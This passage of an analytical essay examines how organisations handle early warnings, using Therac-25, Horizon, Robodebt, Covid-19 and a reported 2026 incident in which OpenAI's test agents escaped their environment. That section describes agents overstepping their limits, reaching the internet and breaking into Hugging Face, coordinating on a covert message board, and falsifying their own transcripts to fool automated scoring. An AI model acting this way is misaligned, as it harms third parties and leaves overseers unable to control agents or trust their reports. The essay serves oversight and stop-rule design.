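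Many organisations assume they could go back to manual work but have never tested this. A company that uses an agent to handle refunds may have kept the written procedure but reassigned the staff who followed it. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described would then make the handover to people slower each year.

In a realistic drill, a company would switch the agent off for an afternoon and measure how long staff take to get the work under control, how many errors they make and how large the backlog becomes. It could set a target, such as handling urgent refunds within 30 minutes, and repeat the drill after major changes. If lives depend on the work, the first drills should use a simulator or involve only a small part of the system. Drills cost money and disrupt work, so an organisation should hold them most often where waiting for the agent to return would do the most harm.

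Having a fallback also affects the decision to stop an agent. A supervisor who thinks stopping it will halt the business has a strong reason to wait for more evidence. If she has seen her colleagues manage without it, she can stop it on suspicion and investigate afterwards.

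## Responding to early warnings

A supervisor may have only seconds to stop a failing system, but the organisation that runs it has often had weeks or years of weaker warnings. A patient complains of a burn, a branch's accounts don't balance, or a monitoring program reports something odd. Kroll and colleagues argue that before disasters such as *Challenger* and Chernobyl, people knew about the hazard and did not act on it. In hindsight, such warnings seem to have stood out more than they did, because nobody collects the ones that came to nothing. Whether an organisation was wrong to carry on depends on what its staff knew at the time and what a pause would have cost.

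### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25, the radiation therapy machine whose operators got used to pressing P after an error message. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the settings were unsafe. AECL omitted many of these from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without justification, put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

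In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and he said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, and AECL's engineers said it could not. In July a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, was also badly burned. AECL couldn't reproduce the fault, but it suspected a switch and changed the design. It then told hospitals that the changes had reduced the hazard at least 100,000-fold, although it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration that it was unsure of the cause.

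Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe how this claim misled a hospital in Yakima, Washington. In December 1985 a patient there developed striped red marks on her hip. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They asked AECL, which replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. But AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury about six months earlier. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected an overdose because the machine was supposed to have become so much safer.

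On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, quickly corrected it and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The screen indicated that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed P to proceed. After the first dose, the patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, and he died five months after the treatment.

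The operator had some reason to press P. According to *The Operator Interface*, which accompanies Leveson and Turner's article, the manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Nearly all of these would have been harmless. The operator had also been told in training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

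AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce Malfunction 54, and again said that an overdose was impossible. The day of testing was weak evidence for that claim. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the accident. If the fault appeared in one treatment in 500, 50 test treatments would miss it nine times out of ten.

The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately took the machine out of use. He and the operator found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster.

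The Therac-20 contained the same software error. When students at the University of Chicago edited the settings in unusual ways, the error did nothing worse than blow fuses, because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off. AECL added hardware safeguards to the Therac-25 only after another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. Leveson and Turner conclude that the hospitals found the problems and forced a slow manufacturer to respond. They also warn against fixing faults one at a time, because complex software will always contain another.

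### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, independent businesspeople whose contracts made them liable for losses. When Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing, the Post Office often demanded it from them. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, and some killed themselves. By 30 September 2026, 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation.

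Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon IT system published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) calls the human impact "disastrous". *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports Williams's finding that the Post Office's leaders should have realised Horizon had faults, but kept up the pretence that its figures were always right. The remaining five volumes will cover the history in order. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), Williams wrote that he was still some months from finishing them and was notifying the people he intended to criticise. Until he publishes them, much of the detailed evidence about who knew what comes from court cases.

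In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a bug in the Horizon accounting system that had affected about 60 branches. According to a note of the meeting, branches might lose confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known, and it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed the data. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster, of theft, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that Fujitsu's expert witness had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Court of Appeal overturned Misra's conviction in 2021.

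A single complaint about Horizon was weak evidence, because a dishonest subpostmaster might also blame the computer, but hundreds of similar complaints from people who did not know each other were much stronger. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see the whole pattern. Yet many subpostmasters recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem, much as AECL told the hospital in Yakima. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, admits in its *We apologise unreservedly* that the organisation did not listen to postmasters.

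The law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, found it impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. This saves prosecutors from having to prove that every till and phone record is reliable. But a subpostmaster needed evidence of faults to challenge the presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of it.

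The government asked for views on changing the presumption in January 2025. A modest reform would require anyone relying on a computer's records to disclose its known faults and error logs. This would impose little burden for a simple device and would have helped defendants in the Horizon cases, although the Post Office might still have failed to disclose everything.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for overpaid welfare recipients. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures for many people. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

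Averaging annual income across fortnights gives wrong figures for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but it looks as if she hid A$1,000 each time. Unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise, the government might demand that she repay benefits.

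The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal that ministers approved left out this warning. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, few other people could use his reasoning. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the scheme was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised.

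Officials also had warnings from the public and their own staff. When newspapers reported many complaints in early 2017, ministers acknowledged that about one in five people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing, but said this showed the checking process was working. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department explaining how the scheme produced wrong debts, but the scheme continued. The responsible minister's office gave journalists personal information about people who had complained, which the commission called an abuse of power.

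The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser found the practice unlawful and while a court case was pending. It later agreed to repay about A$720 million. Unlike Horizon's, Robodebt's software did the calculation as designed, so testing it against its specification would have found nothing wrong. The error was in the specification, and lawyers had identified it before the scheme started.

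### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, gives this timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | What the agents were doing |
|---|---|---|
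| About 26 May | A team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | Reaching the internet through an internal software server |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | Using administrator access to the server, gained the day before |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that the server is compromised and take it offline | Losing access to the server |
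| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Starting new tests |
| 8 July | Tests continue | Reaching the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI notices the intrusion | Breaking into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | Another security alert starts an investigation | Breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection to Hugging Face and begins shutting down the tests | |

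On 27 June the responders had already traced the activity to a test and knew that agents were using the server as a message board. OpenAI's account of that day doesn't explain why the test was allowed to continue. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack computers, so the responders may have seen an alert about an attack as normal. The Therac-25's operators dismissed warnings in a similar way because the machine stopped so often.

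The evidence on 5 July was much stronger, and OpenAI's response was more serious. Its staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server with known weaknesses blocked and reported the flaw to the company that made the software. But they had closed only the routes they knew about, and the agents were still inclined to look for others. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Like AECL after the Hamilton accident, OpenAI fixed one fault and restarted the system without establishing that the wider danger had gone.

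OpenAI's responders found the message board on 27 June, eight days before the server was taken offline. But OpenAI says that neither the board's existence nor the meaning of the agents' communication was apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. The information did not reach the people who needed it to judge whether resuming was safe.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company learned of the intrusion only about a week later. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gives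 two examples of warning signs, the team's observation in May and the alert in June, and OpenAI's staff knew of both at the time.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, when the experiments launched more sets of agents. Stopping the tests even two days after they resumed would therefore have kept many agents from taking part.

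The researchers also found that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The falsifications were small, and where the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the test's automatic scoring rather than people. Still, a responder who relies only on an agent's transcript may be reading something the agent has altered.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's word for most of what its staff knew and decided in May and June. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and this may produce more evidence.

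Human error was only part of the cause of the incident. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. But the agents' behaviour made the human decisions more important, because a company testing such agents cannot assume they will stop by themselves.

### Why organisations carry on

Staff who get used to ignoring false alarms may also dismiss evidence that should change their minds. A patient crying out is much stronger evidence than an error code, but the technician in Marietta dismissed it because he believed an overdose was impossible.

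When responsibility for a system is divided, there can be nobody who is obliged to stop it. One Australian department ran Robodebt while another was responsible for the policy and law behind it. At OpenAI, on-call staff advised on whether the test should stop, and the company has since promised to clarify who decides. An adviser can reasonably think that someone else will make the final decision, and a manager who hears that the experts see no need to stop may think the experts have already decided.

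Stopping can also cause serious problems. These often grow with time, so stopping usually does the least damage early, when the evidence for it is weakest. A hospital that shuts down its only suitable machine has to delay cancer treatment. For the Post Office, admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction that depended on it, so each new prosecution gave the Post Office another reason to defend the system.

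Most of the harm may fall on people other than those who can stop the system. Patients, subpostmasters, welfare recipients and Hugging Face were all harmed by systems they had no power to stop. The people with that power had deadlines, budgets and reputations to protect. Kroll and colleagues describe cultures of "no bad news" and constant rush work as common in the technology industry. In such a culture, reporting a problem has bad consequences for the person who reports it as well as for the organisation.

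### When to stop on a weak signal

Suppose a company tests AI agents, and one test in 1,000 involves a real attempt to break out. A monitoring program raises an alarm in 90% of these tests and in 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 tests, it will raise 90 real alarms and 4,995 false ones. So the chance that an alarm is real is 90/5,085, or about 1.8%.

Suppose also that a pause costs $50,000, a breach costs $10 million, and pausing as soon as the alarm sounds prevents 80% of that loss. The company should pause if

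chance that the alarm is real × loss the pause would prevent > cost of the pause.

With these figures, the left side is 0.018 × $8 million, or about $142,000 using the unrounded probability. This is nearly three times the $50,000 cost of the pause, so the company should stop even though about 55 in 56 alarms are false. The break-even probability is $50,000/$8 million, or about 0.6%.

The staff could instead investigate for 30 minutes and then pause unless they are sure the alarm is false. Suppose the investigation clears 90% of false alarms, but because of the delay, a pause prevents only 70% of the loss instead of 80%. The table compares the options, ignoring the small cost of the investigation.

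| Response to each alarm | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Carry on | $177,000 |
| Pause at once | $85,000 |
| Investigate first, never clearing a real alarm | $59,000 |
| Investigate first, wrongly clearing 30% of real alarms | $96,000 |

Investigating first is the best option unless the staff wrongly clear more than about 22% of real alarms, in which case the company would do better to pause at once. The radiologists missed 30% of cancers when they read mammograms in which cancer was rare, so staff who see 55 false alarms for every real one could realistically exceed that threshold. An immediate pause also becomes more attractive if the company can make it less disruptive, for example by saving each agent's work so that a test can resume where it stopped.

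The result depends heavily on whose losses count. If the company bore only $1 million of the $10 million loss and ignored the rest, the break-even probability would be about 6%, and the company would keep operating after an alarm with a 1.8% chance of being real. Liability for harm to others could correct this if the company expects someone to trace the harm back to it.

Combining warnings can matter even more than improving them. Suppose three teams each receive one alarm of this quality about the same test. A team that knows only about its own alarm would put the chance of a real attempt at 1.8%. If the alarms are independent, someone who knew about two would put it at 24%, and someone who knew about all three at 85%. Alarms about one test often have a shared cause, such as an unusual but harmless program, which would make the combined figures lower. The three alarms may still be strong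 evidence when combined, even if each team dismissed its own.

These figures are invented, and a real company will rarely know the true ones well. But it doesn't need precise probabilities when the possible harm is far greater than the cost of a pause. If a breach costs 200 times as much as a pause and the pause would prevent most of it, pausing is worthwhile whether the chance of a breach is 2% or 5%. The decision is harder when stopping is dangerous too. A hospital that halted its Therac-25 after every message would have left cancer patients untreated, so it needed a better alarm or an interlock more than a stricter rule.

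### Stop rules

A stop rule specifies in advance which warnings require a pause, so that nobody has to argue for one under pressure. OpenAI introduced such a rule after the incident. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the safety, security and research teams are called in and can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

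This rule reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the *Challenger* launch, since a lack of evidence now favours stopping. Applied strictly, it would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But its effect depends on what counts as a false alarm. If staff may clear an alert because the agent was "only" doing its hacking test, they could again let the test continue. The rule should therefore name some events that require a pause whatever the explanation, such as any unauthorised connection to the internet.

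Experience in hospitals suggests that people often don't follow rules that require them to act on early warnings. In 2005 Ken Hillman and colleagues reported a trial in 23 Australian hospitals, 12 of which introduced an emergency team that staff were to call when a patient's pulse, breathing or other signs crossed set limits. Staff in those hospitals called for emergency help nearly three times as often as staff in the other 11. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was about the same in both groups. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who crossed a limit and later went into intensive care. The trial shows that announcing a rule isn't enough to get staff to follow it, though it doesn't show that the rule would fail if everyone did.

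A computer can follow a stop rule more reliably than a tired nurse or engineer. The company could have a program pause the test when it detects a forbidden connection, and require a person to restart it. Too many needless pauses would lead staff to weaken the rule or look for ways around it, so the company should review all pauses regularly and fix the causes of the needless ones.

The rule should also cover restarting. OpenAI stopped its agents' access to the compromised server on 5 July but resumed the tests on 7 July. Before a restart, someone outside the testing team could ask for evidence that the danger has gone, not just that staff have closed the latest route. AECL's explanation after the Hamilton accident would have failed such a review because the company had never reproduced the fault. OpenAI says it will clarify who may approve restoration as well as who may pause a test.

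### Escalation and dissent

Under an escalation rule, staff must pass certain warnings to someone with the authority to stop the system. OpenAI plans to define which behaviours must be escalated, including attempts to get round a security boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. A rule based on the type of event is better than one based on whether staff consider it "serious", because the team that saw the forbidden internet access in May may not have thought it was serious.

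Staff should send the warning to a named person on duty, or to that person's deputy, and log it where other teams can search for it. One person would then be more likely to notice that the events of May, June and July concerned the same server. But if staff escalate everything, that person becomes another supervisor facing a stream of false alarms. A company can limit this by requiring escalation only for a short list of events and grouping alerts about the same system.

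People who receive a warning should also have a duty to reply. Hospitals told AECL about burned patients, and Colleen Taylor wrote to the head of her department, so their warnings reached people who could have acted. As with dissent before a launch, the recipient should have to answer in writing, by a deadline, and say what evidence would change the decision. A written record also makes it harder to dismiss the next similar warning as the first.

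Some staff will need to raise concerns without going through their own managers. A protected channel lets them go to someone independent, such as a safety board, without fear of losing their jobs. It would have been most useful in organisations like the Post Office, where senior people had an interest in believing that the system worked. Staff who use the channel need protection from retaliation in practice as well as in policy, since colleagues in a small team can often guess who made an anonymous report.

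A channel for warnings can fail if the people who receive them treat them as the wrong kind of problem. A recent example, though not one involving an automated system, is the case of Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of murdering seven babies at an English hospital. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report* says that senior managers treated doctors' warnings as a matter for human resources and communications when they should have acted to protect patients. The Australian minister's office likewise treated complaints about Robodebt as bad publicity. An independent recipient needs enough technical knowledge to investigate a warning, or the power to bring in someone who has it.

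Some reports made through protected channels will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them takes time from other safety work. The channels are also slow, so they are better suited to a scheme that harms people over months than to an agent that can copy a database in minutes. For fast failures, the person on duty needs assurance that she won't be penalized for a reasonable pause if the alarm turns out to be false.

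A company can test these arrangements by planting a realistic warning and measuring how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the system. It should split some warnings between teams, so that one team sees an odd connection and another sees an unfamiliar account. If each team files its piece as minor and nobody puts the pieces together, the company has found a weakness with little harm done.

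## What epidemics show about acting on incomplete evidence

Governments facing an epidemic also have to respond to weak warnings, but the harm multiplies while they decide. Early in an outbreak there are few cases and little data, so strict measures look excessive. By the time the evidence is good, there may be a hundred times as many infections. But acting early can also be a mistake. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

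### Britain in early 2020

Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19. In November 2025 she published its findings on the decisions made by the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In her statement on the findings, *Module 2 Report*, she summed up the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month".

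SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group, first met about the virus on 22 January, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). All four UK governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch it. But the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until March, according to *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025). The health department had wrongly assured ministers that the country was well prepared. There was so little testing that nobody could tell how far the virus had spread.

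By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than the government had thought. On 16 March it advised people to keep apart, and to stay at home if anyone in their household had symptoms. A week later it ordered a lockdown. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the lockdown was justified by then, but earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or unnecessary. None of the UK's four governments had a plan for ending it.

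Some of the delay came from careful scientific practice. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that government advisers wanted similar estimates from several independent groups before confirming an important figure. On 11 February 2020, a group at Imperial published its estimate of the share of infected people who die. The official modelling committee did not give a figure in its consensus statement until after 1 March, at least 19 days later. Waiting for other groups reduces the risk of acting on one team's error, but the committee could have passed on the first estimate immediately, labelled as provisional, and confirmed or corrected it later.

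### The cost of a week's delay

If infections double every *d* days, they multiply by 2^(7/*d*) in a week. With a doubling time of three days, the weekly factor is 2^(7/3), or about five. A thousand infections become about 5,000 after one week and 128,000 after three weeks.

| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 128 times |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 38 times |
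| 6 days | 2.2 times | 11 times |

In mid-March 2020, SAGE was working with a doubling time of five or six days. Ferguson later put the true figure at 3.7 to 4.2 days, which would mean infections were more than tripling each week.

An error like this can change what ministers decide. Suppose they suspect that an outbreak is serious and will know for certain in a week. A week of restrictions costs £2 billion. If the outbreak is serious, they will need the restrictions anyway, and acting now would limit the damage to £3 billion. If infections double every three days, waiting would raise the damage to about £15 billion. Waiting therefore risks £12 billion to save £2 billion, so they should act now if the chance that the outbreak is serious is more than 2/(2 + 12), or about 14%. If they wrongly believe that infections double every six days, they will expect waiting to add only £3.7 billion in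 damage, and they will wait unless the chance is more than about 35%.

Real decisions are harder than this example because ministers don't know when better evidence will arrive. Lockdowns also do harm that is hard to measure in money. Hallett lists damage to children's lives, late diagnosis of other illnesses and worse mental health among the harms of Britain's lockdowns.

### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

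The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented. If the lockdown had begun a week earlier, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. The report's executive summary stated that modelling had "established" this.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticised the summary for overstating the certainty of the figure. The regulator had also confirmed with Ferguson, whose evidence included the estimate, that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 was not an estimate of the effect of an earlier lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the inquiry that the word "established"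 had been too definitive. He added that the original paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear, and that the finding about timing was based on all the evidence, not on one model.

That paper, by Edward Knock and colleagues, did give a range. The model put first-wave deaths at 48,600 and estimated that earlier measures would have reduced them to 25,600, with a 95% interval from 15,900 to 38,400. Even if the model's assumptions were correct, earlier measures could therefore have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

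Other critics doubt those assumptions. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson complain that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). The statistician Simon Wood points out in his slides, *RSS Covid*, that deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April. People who died of Covid-19 had typically caught it at least three weeks earlier, so infections may have peaked by 20 March, before the lockdown of 23 March.

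Simmons, writing in *The Spectator*, adds that phone data showed people taking precautions before the lockdown, and that Sweden's deaths followed a similar course without one. Denmark, Norway and Finland introduced stricter measures than Sweden and had far fewer deaths per person in the first wave, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of countries.

If Wood is right, the compulsory lockdown mattered less than the inquiry thought. But when people began to keep apart would still have mattered a great deal, because the same change in behaviour a week earlier would have started from far fewer infections. The model moved both advice and compulsion, so it cannot separate their effects. The critics therefore have a stronger case about which measures the government needed than about how long it could safely wait.

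### How people misjudge exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked what the index would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In their experiments, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Telling people about exponential growth beforehand did not help, and people with everyday experience of growth processes did no better. Wagenaar and another colleague later found that showing people more data points did not help either.

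More specific corrections seem to work better. Lammers, Crusius and Gast surveyed Americans in late March 2020 and found that many thought the virus added a similar number of cases each day. Correcting this misperception increased their support for social distancing. Schonger and Sele found that people underestimated growth less when they saw a doubling time instead of a daily percentage. When the researchers asked how much time a measure would gain, instead of how many cases it would avoid, the median answer was correct.

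These experiments don't show that the same bias delayed Britain's lockdown. SAGE's modellers calculated growth with computers, and they overestimated the doubling time mainly because their data were poor. The bias may have had more influence on ministers and the public, who could easily have thought a few hundred known cases in early March looked manageable. Pressure may also have narrowed their attention.

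### The faulty American test

In early February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent kits for detecting the COVID-19 virus to state laboratories. Within days many laboratories reported that the kits gave positive results for samples containing no virus. The CDC later found that one component was contaminated and another was badly designed. In November NPR reported that a late quality check had suggested the kits might fail a third of the time, but the CDC released them anyway.

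Hospitals and universities could have used their own tests. In normal times they often did so without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests. On 4 February, the health secretary declared an emergency so that the FDA could authorise new tests quickly. But under the FDA's policy, the declaration also meant that laboratories needed this authorisation before they could use their own coronavirus tests.

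In Seattle, Helen Chu, an infectious disease researcher, already had nose swabs from a flu study. On 25 February her team tested some of them for the coronavirus without approval and found it in a local teenager who had not recently travelled. Officials told the team to stop, because its laboratory was not certified to test patients and the participants had not agreed to this use of their samples. By then the CDC had tested fewer than 500 people, apart from those evacuated from abroad. The FDA relaxed its rule on 29 February, 25 days after the emergency declaration. If infections double every four days, they grow about 76-fold in that time.

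The FDA had good reason to worry about inaccurate tests. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorisation. Many were unreliable, and in May it tightened the policy. A sensible rule would have weighed the danger of a poor test against the danger of no test, both of which changed as the virus spread. The FDA could have let established laboratories start immediately, as long as they sent a sample of their results elsewhere for checking. Instead, public testing depended on a single kit, and its failure affected laboratories across the country at once.

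### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea had a similar shortage of tests in 2015, when an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people. It then changed its law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when the country had only four known cases, health officials met about 20 companies at a railway station in Seoul, asked them to develop tests and promised rapid approval. They approved the first test on 4 February, the day the American emergency declaration took effect. By mid-March South Korea had tested more than a quarter of a million people. It brought a large outbreak in the city of Daegu under control without a national lockdown.

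Taiwan acted even earlier. On 31 December 2019 its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city with the first known cases, to check passengers for symptoms. On 20 January, the day before it found its first case, Taiwan activated a command centre that it had planned after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Within weeks officials had stopped mask exports, begun rationing masks and linked people's travel records to their health insurance files, so that doctors could see which patients had been in an affected area. Seven people in Taiwan died of Covid-19 in 2020, out of a population of more than 23 million.

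Taiwan is an island and could close its borders more easily than most countries. Using travel and phone data to monitor people in quarantine also restricted their privacy in ways other governments might not accept. But the South Korean and Taiwanese governments acted on much the same international evidence as the British and American governments. South Korea and Taiwan had also recently had outbreaks of a similar disease and had changed their laws and institutions afterwards.

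Despite its success, Taiwan was less well prepared for the next stage. When a large outbreak began in May 2021, only about 1% of its people had received a vaccine, possibly because few had felt any urgency while there was so little disease.

### England's second wave and the missing cases

By autumn 2020 Britain's governments had better data and the experience of one lockdown. Even so, England, Wales and Northern Ireland again acted late, while Scotland slowed the growth in cases with quick, strict local measures. In September SAGE suggested a short "circuit breaker" lockdown for England. The UK government chose weaker restrictions, then imposed a second national lockdown on 5 November. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions but did not begin a short lockdown until 23 October.

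During this period, an error in England also hid part of the epidemic. Public Health England, which collected test results, was using an old Excel format whose sheets hold at most 65,536 rows. When a sheet was full, further cases were left out of the file. Fetzer and Graeber, in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, report that between 25 September and 2 October the error delayed the referral of 15,841 cases to contact tracers, around 15 to 20% of the total. The infected people received their results, but nobody contacted the people they might have infected.

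The agency found the error on 3 October. Until then, the published figures had been about 2,000 cases a day too low on average. The UK's daily count had stayed near 7,000 for four days, which could have led people to think that growth was slowing. Automatically comparing the number of cases sent with the number received would have exposed the problem on the first day.

The error affected some areas much more than others, largely by chance, so Fetzer and Graeber could compare what happened next. Their *Non-Technical Summary* links the error to over 1,500 deaths, and they put the extra infections at around 125,000. The deaths come to about one for every 11 delayed cases. This ratio seems high for a delay of about a week because the estimate includes everyone further down each chain of infection over the following six weeks.

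The comparison is good evidence that the delay did harm, but how much is less certain. Johns Hopkins' *Does Contact Tracing Work?* notes that the affected areas might have differed in other ways that made cases grow faster. About half of the missing cases were in two northern regions, according to City A.M.'s *Excel glitch “propelled England to a different stage of the pandemic”*. Infections there were already rising quickly. Tracers at the time were also reaching only about half of all contacts within 24 hours, so it would be surprising if they had prevented so many infections.

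### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It infected up to 230 of them and killed one. The virus resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population.

Vaccination began on 1 October. By then nobody had found an outbreak anywhere else, even though the southern hemisphere had been through its winter. The government stopped the programme in December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all. This risk would have been well worth taking in a severe pandemic,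 but none occurred.

Joseph Califano, the health secretary under the next president, asked two Harvard academics, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) they described experts who were overconfident in theories based on little evidence and eager to make politicians do the right thing. Nobody had given Ford a probability. When asked afterwards, the experts put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they had presented the danger so that refusing the programme seemed irresponsible.

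Neustadt and Fineberg's most useful criticism was that the government had decided more than it needed to. In March it had to decide whether to make the vaccine, because production would take months. Even a 2% chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 would have justified making it. But the government didn't yet have to decide whether to inject everyone. Officials combined the two decisions and didn't plan what would make them reconsider.

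The programme's supporters reasonably objected that if the government stockpiled vaccine and waited, it might act too late, because influenza could cross the country in weeks while vaccinating the population would take months. But the government could have set a review for September, after the southern winter, and required some evidence of spread outside Fort Dix before vaccinating healthy people. It might still have offered the vaccine to those at highest risk. The danger was that a sudden outbreak in October would have caught most Americans unprotected.

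### From Covid-19 to AI

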